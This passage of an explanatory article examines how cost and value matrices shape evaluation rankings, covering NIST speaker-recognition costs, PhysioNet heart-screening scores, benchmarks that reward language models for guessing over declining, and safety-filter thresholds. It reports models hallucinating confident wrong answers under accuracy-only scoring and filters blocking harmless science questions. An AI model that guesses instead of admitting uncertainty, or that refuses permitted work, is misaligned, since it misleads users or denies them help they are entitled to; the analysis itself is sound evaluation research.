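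One way is to split the choice into two binary decisions. The lower threshold separates patients who go home from those who get any further attention. The upper one separates patients who get treatment straight away from everyone else. With the costs from the worked example (50 for a miss, 10 for a false alarm, and 5 or 2 for abstaining on an ill or a healthy patient), the costs divide as follows:

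| Decision | Cost of wrongly saying no | Cost of wrongly saying yes | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any further attention? | 50 − 5 = 45 | 2 | 4.3% |
| Treatment straight away? | 5 | 10 − 2 = 8 | 61.5% |

An ill patient who goes home incurs both costs in the "no" column, 45 + 5 = 50, and one who goes to a specialist incurs only the 5. The costs for healthy patients add up in the same way. In the earlier comparison with abstention, classifier X cost 1,100, of which 570 came from the first decision and 530 from the second. Classifier Y cost 585, with 325 from the first decision and 260 from the second, so Y is better at both.

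Each decision has its own point on the ROC curve and its own tangent. At a prevalence of 10%, the slopes are 0.4 for the lower threshold and 14.4 for the upper one. An evaluator can also read a decision curve at both thresholds, or calculate a bounded score for each threshold's range. If one classifier is better at the lower threshold and another at the upper, the evaluator also has to weigh the two decisions against each other. The two error costs add up to 47 for the first decision and 13 for the second, so the same difference in bounded score counts 3.6 times as much at the lower threshold. A matrix with an abstention row therefore requires three numbers, the two thresholds and this ratio.

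The ranges can have very different widths. In the earlier example of a specialist who might be less sensitive on difficult cases, the lower threshold hardly moved, while the upper one fell by more than 27 percentage points. The relative importance of the two decisions also changed, so two bounded scores with fixed weights give only an approximate answer. An exact calculation resets both thresholds for each possible value matrix and averages the resulting costs. If abstaining is never the best choice under a matrix, the calculation uses the single forced-choice threshold for that matrix. The calculation again requires each test case's predicted probability and true class.

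## Values fixed in advance by public evaluations

A competition needs a single ranking, so its organisers have to choose values even when users disagree. If they publish the values before anyone submits results, entrants can't later pick a metric that favours their own system. But all entrants then build for the same costs, even if those costs don't suit the people who will use the systems.

### Speaker recognition

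The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run evaluations of speaker recognition since 1996. A system receives sample recordings of a target speaker and has to decide whether that person is talking in a new recording. A miss is a failure to recognise the target, and a false alarm is mistaking someone else for the target. NIST scores systems with a detection cost function:

cost = C(miss) × P × miss rate + C(false alarm) × (1 − P) × false-alarm rate.

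P is the assumed prevalence, the share of recordings in which the target is speaking. NIST chooses it to represent an application, and it differs from the share in the test data. NIST then divides the cost by that of the best system that ignores the recordings, as in Ferrer's normalised expected cost. With all the settings below, that system always answers "no", and the result simplifies to

normalised cost = miss rate + β × false-alarm rate,

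where β = C(false alarm) × (1 − P) / (C(miss) × P). The last two columns give the normalised cost of two invented systems. S misses 10% of targets and has a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, while T misses 30% and has a false-alarm rate of 0.05%.

| Evaluation | Cost of a miss, of a false alarm | Assumed prevalence | β | S | T |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 10, 1 | 1% | 9.9 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| 2010, core test | 1, 1 | 0.1% | 999 | 5.10 | 0.80 |
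| 2012 | 1, 1 | 1% and 0.1% | 99 and 999 | 2.85 | 0.57 |
| 2021 | 1, 1 | 1% and 5% | 99 and 19 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 2024 | 1, 1 | 1% and 0.5% | 99 and 199 | 0.85 | 0.37 |

When there are two settings, NIST averages their normalised costs. The 2024 values come from NIST (2024). *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Singer, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes that evaluation as the latest in the series.

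S is better under the old settings, but in 2010 it would have done five times worse than a system that always answers "no". Real entrants would have raised their thresholds in response, but the trade-off they were optimizing for had changed greatly. The old settings treated a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. At an unchanged prevalence of 1%, the new β would reverse that ratio.

With both costs set to 1, the unnormalised cost is the error rate in an imagined population where targets are rare. NIST has therefore in effect used accuracy since 2010, and the asymmetry between the errors comes entirely from the assumed prevalence. This loses nothing in a binary evaluation, because only β affects the ranking, but it makes it harder to see what cost anyone assigns to a false alarm.

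The changes reflected research aims more than the needs of any particular user. According to Gonzalez-Rodriguez, in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems*, a history of the series up to 2014, NIST designed each evaluation by balancing entrants' suggestions against its sponsors' priorities. The 2010 change was meant to encourage good calibration at extremely low false-alarm rates. NIST (2012) explains that adding a second, higher prevalence would make the measure more stable and reward calibration over a wider range. Neither reason concerns how much harm a false alarm does. Gonzalez-Rodriguez points out that false alarms should count as much worse than misses in a high-security system, but misses should count as much worse in a service where the main aim is to avoid annoying genuine users. A very low prevalence suits a search for one voice in a huge archive.

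Averaging normalised costs is a value judgement. In 2012, always answering "no" had a cost of 0.01 at one prevalence and 0.001 at the other. Dividing by these figures before averaging gives the rarer setting ten times the relative weight it would have in an average of the raw costs. NIST also computes the cost separately for groups of trials and averages the results, so a rare group counts as much as a common one. In the 2024 audio test, for example, it grouped trials by sex, by whether the recordings came from the same kind of source and by whether they were in the same language.

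### How entrants adapted

The 2010 settings required a much larger test. At a β of 999, one false alarm among 100,000 recordings of other speakers adds 0.01 to the normalised cost, so a few errors could change the ranking. Gonzalez-Rodriguez reports that the core test grew from almost 100,000 trials in 2008 to 750,000 in 2010 to make very low false-alarm rates measurable.

Entrants also had to learn to set thresholds. Until 2010 they submitted a yes-or-no decision with each score. NIST reported the cost of those decisions alongside the lowest cost any threshold could have achieved, which made it easy to spot a system that ranked recordings well but used a bad threshold. Gonzalez-Rodriguez calls the choice of threshold perhaps the most critical part of a submission.

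Since 2012, NIST has required a likelihood ratio instead of a decision. The ratio is how many times more probable the recording is if the target is speaking than if someone else is. NIST counts it as a "yes" when it exceeds the threshold β. A bank or a court with different costs can calculate its own β and apply it to the same output, so the published costs determine which system wins but not how others must use it. Applying a different β works well only if the ratios are also accurate near that value, which a good score at β = 99 and β = 199 doesn't guarantee.

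NIST therefore also reports log loss with the two classes weighted equally, which NIST (2010) describes as not specific to an application. The 2012 plan notes the drawback that recordings obviously of someone else have a large influence on this measure, although every system rejects them. The plan suggests a variant restricted to the region where a system misses at least 10% of targets. The bounded scores of the previous section address the same problem by leaving out thresholds that nobody would use.

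Competition had less welcome effects. Gonzalez-Rodriguez says that entrants formed large consortia and submitted combinations of up to tens of systems, which were valid but unrealistic, and that risky new ideas suffered because they couldn't immediately match mature ones. The cost function has no term for the resources needed to run all those systems. Any ranking that ignores those resources would encourage such combinations, whatever the values of β. The advantage of combining systems may also have shrunk. Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* that single models performed competitively with combined ones in the 2024 evaluation, in which 11 teams took part.

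The usual alternative metric is the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally frequent. Two systems can have the same equal error rate and still perform very differently at the low false-alarm rates that NIST cares about. It's hard to check how often the two metrics produced different winners, because NIST's rules forbid entrants to publish comparisons with named rivals without the rivals' consent, and NIST's summary omits the names.

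### Old settings that outlive their evaluation

Researchers also use NIST's costs and prevalences outside its evaluations. *Bidirectional Attention for Text-Dependent Speaker Verification* (2020) uses costs of 10 and 1 with a prevalence of 1%, ten years after NIST replaced those values in its core test. *ResSKNet-SSDP* attributes a prevalence of 1% to the 2010 evaluation, whose new setting was 0.1%. The higher prevalence makes β 99 instead of 999. Two papers can therefore both report a "minimum detection cost" with weights that differ by a factor of ten or a hundred.

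The convention was still in use in 2026. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026), published on the contest's website, sets both error costs at 1 and the prevalence at 1% for systems that recognise speakers across languages. The detection cost is only a secondary metric, and it is calculated at the best threshold for each system, so a good score doesn't show that the entrant could choose a good threshold. The formula includes only the two error costs and has no term for passing a doubtful recording to a human examiner.

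### Partial credit for similar diagnoses

PhysioNet, an archive of medical recordings, has a yearly challenge. In 2020 the task was to diagnose heart rhythms from electrocardiograms. The scoring matrix gave full credit for the right diagnosis and partial credit for mistaking one condition for another that doctors treat similarly.

Partial credit softens the penalty for some wrong answers, and it can also change which answer scores best on average. Suppose a patient has a 40% chance of condition A and a 30% chance each of B and C. If B and C have similar treatments, so that confusing them earns half credit, naming B earns 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. Naming A earns only 0.40, although A is the most probable condition. This scoring is sensible if the treatment for B helps patients with C. If doctors later treat the two conditions differently, the old matrix will reward the wrong answer.

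### The "unknown" class in the heart-murmur challenge

The 2022 challenge used heart-sound recordings from 1,452 patients in Brazil, most of them children. *Heart murmur detection from phonocardiogram recordings* (Reyna, Kiarashi and colleagues, 2023) describes two tasks: detecting murmurs (unusual sounds from turbulent blood flow) and predicting whether a full examination would find abnormal heart function.

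For the murmur task, an expert had labelled each patient's murmur as present, absent or unknown, where "unknown" meant that the expert couldn't tell. The organisers assigned these values:

| Algorithm's answer | Expert: present | Expert: unknown | Expert: absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Unknown | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Absent | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An algorithm's score, called its weighted accuracy, is its total divided by the highest possible total. The weight of 5 reflects the view that clinicians may tolerate several false alarms to avoid one missed diagnosis. The weight of 3 is meant to reward recognising that a recording is inadequate for diagnosis.

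In this challenge, "unknown" earns points only if the expert was also unsure, so it differs from abstention in the sense used so far. An algorithm that rates "present" and "absent" as about equally likely on a clear recording earns nothing by answering "unknown". In the screening process the organisers had in mind, however, "unknown" and "present" both send the patient to a specialist. Reyna, Kiarashinejad and colleagues (2022), in *Heart Murmur Detection from Phonocardiogram Recordings*, the challenge's website, give a cost formula for murmur detection that treats the two answers alike, but they ranked the entries by weighted accuracy. An algorithm that labels a child with a murmur "unknown" therefore earns none of the 5 points for that child, even though the referral is the same as for "present".

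The weights changed the ranking. The most accurate entry, Care4MyHeart, matched the expert's label for 85% of patients but tied for sixth. The winner, HearHeart, matched it for 80%. Two entries had an accuracy of 21% and a weighted accuracy of 0.525, the same scores as answering "present" for every patient. They finished ahead of five teams, one of which matched the expert's label for 73% of patients.

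### The cost of screening a heart

For the task of predicting abnormal heart function, the organisers published a formula in dollars. If an algorithm refers a share x of n patients to an expert, the cost per patient is

10 + g(x) + 10,000 × TP/n + 50,000 × FN/n,

where g(x) = 25 + 397x − 1,718x² + 11,296x⁴.

The 10 is the cost of the algorithm, g(x) the cost of the experts, 10,000 the cost of treating each ill patient found, and 50,000 the cost of each late or missed treatment. Reyna and colleagues designed g so that an expert examination is cheapest, at $244, when a quarter of patients are referred for one. An examination costs $1,000 when half of the patients are referred and $10,000 when all of them are.

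The published scores of the winner, CUED_Acoustics, fit a test set of 477 patients on which it found 225 of the 242 ill patients, missed 17 and referred 173 healthy ones. The share referred is 398/477, or 83.4%, so the calculation is:

- algorithm: 10
- experts: 25 + 331 − 1,196 + 5,475 = 4,635
- treatment: 10,000 × 225/477 = 4,717
- missed patients: 50,000 × 17/477 = 1,782

The total is $11,144, which matches the published score. The same method gives the counts for two other entries. The weighted accuracy in the table uses weights of 5 for ill patients and 1 for healthy ones. The organisers defined this version for the task but didn't use it for the ranking.

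| | CUED_Acoustics | Leicester Fox | Murmur Mia! | Refer everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ill patients missed | 17 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Healthy patients referred | 173 | 81 | 225 | 235 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 62.1% | 52.8% | 50.7% |
| Area under the ROC curve | 0.693 | 0.662 | 0.682 | 0.500 |
| Weighted accuracy | 0.821 | 0.598 | 0.844 | 0.837 |
| Cost per patient | $11,144 | $13,844 | $14,228 | $15,083 |
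| Official rank by cost | 1 | 26 | 28 | – |

Leicester Fox had the highest accuracy of the ranked teams but came 26th. Murmur Mia! had the third-largest area under the ROC curve but referred 467 of the 477 patients, so its low rank is probably due more to its threshold than to its ability to tell patients apart. Referring everyone would have scored higher than the winner on weighted accuracy. The organisers' two scores for the same task therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether the winning algorithm is worth using.

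Weighted accuracy and the cost formula disagree because weighted accuracy treats a miss as five times as bad as a false alarm however busy the experts are, whereas under the cost formula the cost of a referral depends on how many other patients are referred. One more referral adds a cost equal to the slope of g, which is 397 − 3,436x + 45,184x³. Finding an ill patient saves $50,000 − $10,000 = $40,000, so an algorithm should refer a patient when the chance of illness exceeds the slope divided by 40,000. Leicester Fox referred 47% of patients, and at that workload the slope is about $3,400 and the threshold 8.5%. Of the patients it didn't refer, 39% were ill, so it should have referred many more. At the winner's workload, the slope is about $23,800 and the threshold 59%.

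Even the winner seems to have referred too many patients. Only 57% of those it referred were ill, below the threshold of 59%, and the least suspicious cases were presumably less likely to be ill than the average referral. Dropping ten referrals at random would have cut the expected cost by about $5 per patient, and dropping the ten with the lowest predicted probabilities should have saved more. Entrants could hardly have hit the optimum exactly, because their programs processed patients one at a time and the right threshold depended on how many others they would refer.

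### How much rests on the numbers

With the other costs unchanged, Leicester Fox would have beaten CUED_Acoustics if a missed patient had cost less than about $34,500 instead of $50,000. The runner-up, prna, cost only $259 more per patient than the winner. Over the test set, that is about $124,000, roughly the cost of missing three patients minus the cost of the treatment they would have had.

The evidence for the values doesn't support that much precision. The organisers developed the expert-cost curve with clinical collaborators, but in the paper they cite no data for the 10,000 or the 50,000 and report no formal elicitation. The assumed capacity is also odd for these patients, because examinations are cheapest when a quarter of patients are referred for one. Half of the test patients had abnormal heart function, so even a perfect algorithm would have referred twice that share.

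Reyna and colleagues call cost-based scoring controversial, partly because healthcare spending is a poor proxy for health needs. In a community with little access to care, for instance, a missed disease may lead to little spending but do great harm. They defend the formula by arguing that cost limits how many people a poor region can screen, and say that each health system should adapt it to its own disease prevalence and resources. *From theoretical models to practical deployment* later adapts its authors' 2022 entry for portable devices in places with few resources, and examines underdiagnosis more closely.

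Entrants who know the formula can also optimise it without solving the medical problem. Two teams in the abnormal-function task scored exactly $15,083, the cost of referring everyone, and six ranked teams did worse. There is no evidence that anyone did this on purpose, and a broken program would produce the same score. The organisers limited tuning by scoring at most ten official entries per team on hidden validation data and only one on the final test set. They also retrained the algorithms on data with shuffled labels, which should ruin the performance of any algorithm that learns from its training data. Of the 53 working entries, 18 either crashed or did at least as well as before. Because the organisers hadn't announced the check, they didn't disqualify anyone for failing it.

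The organisers had already revised the scoring once. During a trial phase from February to April 2022, teams submitted 293 entries and commented on the metric. The cost formula appeared on 1 May, along with the new task of predicting abnormal heart function. Entrants could therefore point out problems with the metric before it determined the ranking, and the organisers still fixed the values before anyone saw a result on the final test set.

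## Scoring language models that may decline to answer

A language model that is asked a factual question can give the right answer, give a wrong one, or say that it doesn't know. The error penalty ω applies here unchanged, with a right answer worth 1, declining worth 0 and a wrong answer worth −ω. Take two new models, unrelated to the classifiers P and Q used earlier. Model P answers everything and is right 70% of the time. Model Q is right on 55% of questions, wrong on 10%, and declines the other 35%. Their values are

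P: 0.70 − 0.30 × ω

Q: 0.55 − 0.10 × ω.

P is better when errors carry no penalty. The two are equal at a penalty of ω = 0.15/0.20 = 0.75, and Q is better at any higher penalty. At a penalty of 4, the figure Gupta used for IT requests, P is worth −0.50 and Q is worth 0.15.

Suppose Q is the same model as P, except that it may decline to answer. Of every 100 questions, Q withholds 15 right answers and 20 wrong ones, so 43% of the withheld answers would have been right. This percentage equals the confidence threshold, ω/(1 + ω), when the penalty ω is 0.75. Scoring by accuracy sets the penalty to zero, so a model should answer even when its best guess is almost certainly wrong.

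### Why common benchmarks favour guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this incentive helps to explain why language models keep producing hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements. In the first of the two stages they describe, a model learns from a large body of text. Some facts in that text, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot infer the ones it has hardly seen. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong after this stage.

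Further training could teach the model to decline such questions. But developers choose their data, methods and models partly by benchmark scores, and most benchmarks give 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Under that rule, any answer with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reviewed ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model grades responses from 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" could get a 3 or 4, and an answer with factual errors a 5 or 6. Kalai and colleagues conclude that separate tests for hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks favour guessing.

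A revised version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), includes a real counterpart to P and Q. It compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to always guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
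| GPT-5-mini, told to always guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

By accuracy o4-mini is ahead, but a penalty of just 0.08 is enough to put GPT-5-mini in front. When both have to guess, GPT-5-mini is also the more accurate, so o4-mini's lead came from guessing more often and not from knowing more. The guesses that GPT-5-mini added were right only about 9% of the time. (At a penalty of 1, both models are worth less than nothing on these questions, and a user should ask neither.)

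The incentive is real, but how much hallucination it causes is harder to say. GPT-5-mini declined nearly two-thirds of the questions, so its developer was evidently willing to give up some accuracy. More direct evidence comes from training. According to *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), reinforcement learning that rewards only right answers often worsens a model's calibration and makes it give more wrong answers in other subjects. The paper's remedy, which improved calibration, is to have the model state its confidence in each answer and to add a Brier score to the reward.

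### Stating the penalty in the question

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. Each question includes an instruction to answer only if more than t confident, because a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, a right one gains 1 and "I don't know" scores 0. The penalty follows from the threshold formula. Thresholds of 50%, 75% and 90% give penalties of 1, 3 and 9 (the 3 is misprinted as 2 in the 2025 paper). Some human examinations, such as India's JEE, have used similar penalties and explained them in the instructions.

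If the prompt states the threshold, a single model can adapt and be best at every threshold. Otherwise, a model that abstains often and one that rarely abstains can each be best for some users, and a benchmark has to favour one of them. Kalai and colleagues want to add stated thresholds to established benchmarks, including SWE-bench, which tests models on fixing software.

The 2026 paper tried the idea on four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. It also tested a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. GPT-5's average scores were:

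| | Without the remedy | With the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule not stated, penalty 0 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Rule not stated, penalty 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Rule stated, penalty 0 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Rule stated, penalty 1 | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The other three models showed the same pattern. When the prompt doesn't state the rule, adopting the remedy lowers accuracy, which gives teams a reason not to adopt it. When the prompt states the rule, the remedy improves the score at both penalties. At a penalty of zero, however, the improvement comes from a different procedure, because the prompt tells the model never to decline. When its two answers disagree, the model therefore picks the better one instead of declining. The experiment shows that a system can decline in ordinary use without losing accuracy on a test, if it can distinguish the two situations.

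That proviso matters because, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, users rarely state a threshold. A model might follow every stated rule and still guess freely when none is given. A benchmark that leaves the rule out of the prompt is closer to ordinary use, but it must apply one penalty for all users, and no single penalty suits all uses. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the load limit of an elevator. Testing at several stated penalties avoids the need to choose one, but it doesn't show how a model will behave when a user states none.

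Many answers also don't fit any of the three outcomes. "Probably 1912, but check" falls between a plain answer and a refusal, and its value depends on whether the user will check.

### Do models act on a stated penalty?

In the four-model test, the models declined more often as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but still not nearly often enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better to decline every question.

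Smaller models seem to hardly respond to the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four openly published models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, they declined 20% of questions on average, and 91% when Moon added a line telling them to reply only with an answer or "I abstain". Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% should have made the models decline more often, but the share they declined fell by less than one percentage point with the added line and by 5.5 points without it.

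If an evaluator introduced a penalty and the "I abstain" line together, abstentions would rise sharply, and the evaluator might attribute the increase to the penalty when the wording had caused all of it. Checking individual questions helps to expose this mistake. A model whose confidence in its answers is fixed should never decline a question at a low threshold and then answer it at a higher one. One of Moon's models was inconsistent in this way on 40% of the questions.

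Unreliable confidence can't be the whole explanation for the models' failure to follow the threshold, because they also failed when Moon gave them the probability of being correct. The prompt showed a model its own earlier answer, the chance that the answer was correct, and the threshold, then asked whether to give the answer or abstain. The model only had to compare two numbers in the prompt. On a scale where following the rule exactly scores 1 and ignoring the threshold scores 0, the average was 0.04. A model that responded gradually to the threshold would also score well below 1 (0.22 in Moon's illustration), but 0.04 is low even by that standard.

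Moon's review of earlier experiments suggests that larger models do better, though not consistently. In one experiment, leading models declined more questions as the penalty grew, but the increase was too small. In another, the abstention rate hardly changed. In a third, GPT-4o declined 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, when it should have declined only those it was less than 10% confident of answering correctly. Kalai and colleagues found the opposite error, declining too few questions, at high thresholds.

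Training a model on stated thresholds helped only partly. Moon trained one of the models to decide whether to answer at two thresholds, but it didn't apply other thresholds consistently. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, but its decisions often differed from those of the rule used to train it.

A more dependable method is to have a separate program decide whether to give the model's answer. The program asks the model whether its answer is correct, converts the reply into a probability using questions with known answers, and withholds the answer if the probability is too low. Raising the threshold can then never increase the number of answers, but the probabilities still have to be right. In Moon's test, this method beat the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 50% when Moon fitted the conversion on the same kind of questions. When Moon fitted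 it on one set of questions and applied it to another, the method did worse than the line at a threshold of 75%. A company that knows its own penalty should therefore fit the conversion on questions from its own users.

### What a fixed penalty does to the rankings

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by the AI evaluation company Artificial Analysis, penalizes every model for wrong answers. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the penalty is 1 and the threshold is 50%. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test, reported that only three models scored above zero. Grok 4 and GPT-5 shared the highest accuracy, 39%. The paper's figures imply that Grok 4 was wrong on another 39% of questions and GPT-5 on 49%, for net scores of about 0 and −10.

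Scores have risen a great deal since then, although a revision in October 2026 removed questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the results page for the revised test, had different leaders for accuracy and net score at the start of November. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but came third on net score with 46. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54. The page also gives Gemini's hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't fully right. From these figures one can work out roughly how often each model was right and wrong, and what it would be worth at other penalties:

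| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Declined or partly right | 10% | 37% |
| Value at a penalty of 0 | 0.68 | 0.59 |
| Value at a penalty of 1 (the net score) | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Value at a penalty of 4 | −0.20 | 0.40 |

Claude is better for anyone whose penalty is below about 0.5, and Gemini is better for everyone else. The last row assumes that each model answers the same questions whatever the penalty. If Claude's confidence helps predict whether its answers are correct, a user could withhold the doubtful ones and might get more value from Claude than from Gemini, since Claude can evidently answer more questions correctly.

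A net score can also hide a difference that matters to users. In September, on the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found Claude Fable 5.1 level with its predecessor, Fable 5. The newer model answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4%, but the published rates imply that its wrong answers also rose by 1.8 points, from 22.0% to 23.8%. These changes cancel out only if the penalty for a wrong answer is exactly 1. For a user whose penalty is 3, the older model is better.

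The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions a model doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines, so it doesn't measure how much the model knows. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published on 17 November, gives rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. If a model is right on 70% of questions, a rate of 59% means that it is wrong on about 18% of all questions. Astra was second only to Claude Fable 5.2 in accuracy despite its high rate. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in early November, 4%, but it wasn't among the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

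The rate has a worse fault as a score. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave AA-Omniscience a weight of 15% in its overall Intelligence Index, made up of 10% for accuracy and 5% for "non-hallucination". Including the second part goes some way towards what Kalai and colleagues asked for, a headline ranking in which wrong answers count against a model. But suppose that non-hallucination is one minus the hallucination rate, and that a model is right on 68% of questions, wrong on 22%, and declines 10%. It contributes

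10 × 0.68 + 5 × (1 − 0.22/0.32) = 8.36 points.

If, in every 100 questions, the model now correctly answers one that it used to decline, and nothing else changes, accuracy rises to 69%. But wrong answers now make up 22 of the 31 questions it doesn't answer correctly, instead of 22 of 32, and the contribution falls to 8.35. The drop is tiny, but it could not occur under any value matrix in which a right answer is worth more than declining. Replacing the two parts with a net score would remove the fault.

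### Questions that have no answer

So far, declining has been worth the same on every question. But some questions have no answer, for instance because they rest on a false premise or leave out something essential. Declining such a question is the correct response, while declining an answerable one is a loss. With an error penalty of 1, the values might be:

| Response | Question has an answer | Question has no answer |
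|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | not possible |
| Wrong or invented answer | −1 | −1 |
| Decline | 0 | 1 |

Suppose a question has a 30% chance of having no answer, and the model would get it right 80% of the time if it has one. An answer is right with probability 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, so answering has an expected value of 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. Declining has an expected value of 0.30 × 1 = 0.30, so the model should decline. If declining were worth 0 in both columns, the model should answer. The credit for correctly declining changes the best decision because it applies to one cell rather than a whole column.

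Whether a refusal deserves that credit depends on the information it gives the user. If a patient asks about the dose of a drug that doesn't exist, "there is no such drug" corrects a potentially dangerous mistake, while "I don't know" leaves the patient to look elsewhere and is worth little more than it would be on any other question.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses 20 datasets to test whether models decline to answer when they should. Some questions have unknown answers, false premises, missing details or outdated information. Among the 20 models tested, larger ones did little better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training targets. All 20 models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

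*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable questions from unsolvable ones but don't decline to answer the unsolvable ones. If so, the models already have the information needed for a good decision, and better training or a separate program could use it.

Stating a penalty for wrong answers may not help a model that fails to detect that every option is wrong. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions from which the researchers removed the correct option. Some of its prompts don't mention that the correct option may be missing. Under these prompts, a right answer earns 4 points, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses 0.5, 1 or 2 points. If three options remained and one were right, a random guess would have an expected score of 4/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 at the largest penalty and a positive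 expected score at the other two. Guessing is therefore consistent with maximizing the expected score for a model that wrongly treats one option as correct. At these penalties, the test measures whether models detect the missing option more than whether they take the scoring into account.

As with UtilityBench, the mix of questions affects which model ranks first, so an evaluator should reweight the two classes to match the questions users ask. A program that declined every question would get a perfect score on a test containing only unanswerable questions.

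### Safety filters

Developers also make models refuse requests that could help someone do harm, and many put a filter in front of the model to catch such requests. The filter is a binary classifier with harmful requests as the positive class, so a miss passes a harmful request to the model and a false alarm blocks a harmless one.

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, and this has a large effect on the comparison. Suppose that one request in 1,000 is harmful. A lenient filter misses 20% of harmful requests and blocks 0.2% of harmless ones, while a strict filter misses 5% and blocks 2%. Out of a million requests, they do the following:

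| | Harmful requests passed | Harmless requests blocked | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1,000 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Lenient filter | 200 | 1,998 | 99.8% |
| Strict filter | 50 | 19,980 | 98.0% |

Having no filter gives the highest accuracy. Compared with no filter, the lenient filter stops 800 harmful requests and blocks 1,998 harmless ones, so it is worth having if passing a harmful request is more than about 2.5 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. The strict filter stops another 150 harmful requests but blocks another 17,982 harmless ones, so it is better than the lenient filter only if passing a harmful request is more than about 120 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. That is surely true for instructions that could help someone build a weapon, and surely not for a rude joke. The threshold should therefore vary with the kind of harm, just as the threshold for card payments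 should vary with the size of the payment.

On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, the strict filter would misclassify 3.5% of requests and the lenient one 10.1%. A developer who chose the strict filter on that basis would then find that more than 95% of the requests it blocked in use were harmless. The break-even ratio also depends on how common harmful requests are where the filter is used. If one request in 100 were harmful, the ratio would drop from 120 to about 12.

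Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 came with an optional fallback that sends flagged messages to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, rather than blocking them. This is a form of abstention in which another model answers by default. A harmless user then gets a slightly worse answer rather than none. If that is a tenth as bad as being blocked, the strict filter becomes worthwhile at a ratio of 12 instead of 120, provided that the weaker model's answers to dangerous requests do no harm. If a fifth of the harm still occurs, the ratio is 15.

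A model's rank can depend on how the evaluator scores flagged requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a deeplearning.ai article, reports that the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways. When the fallback model's answers counted, Fable 5 came second on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with 93.18%. When every flagged question counted as a failure, it came 94th, with 55.56%. Its score on Vals AI's overall index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%. The first method suits users with the fallback switched on, and the second suits those who would get a refusal.

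Comparing filters as in the table above requires the miss rate on harmful requests and the false-alarm rate on harmless ones. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in June that, according to Anthropic, fewer than 5% of sessions trigger Fable 5's fallback on average. This share includes both correct flags and false alarms, but because harmful requests are rare, it is close to the false-alarm rate. If only 1,000 of a million requests were harmful and a filter flagged 5% of the million, at least 98% of the flagged requests would be harmless. The share does not show how many harmful requests are missed, because a filter that flagged 5% of requests at random would have the same share.

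An average over all sessions also doesn't show who gets the false alarms. Artificial Analysis recorded the fallback on about 8% of its test tasks, mostly scientific questions. The gap between Vals AI's two scores on GPQA Diamond implies that the fallback model supplied right answers to about 38% of the questions, so the filter must have flagged at least that many. These are examination questions with no harmful purpose. Students and researchers in the sciences may therefore trigger the filter many times as often as the average user, so a developer who wants to set its threshold fairly also needs a false-alarm rate for that group.
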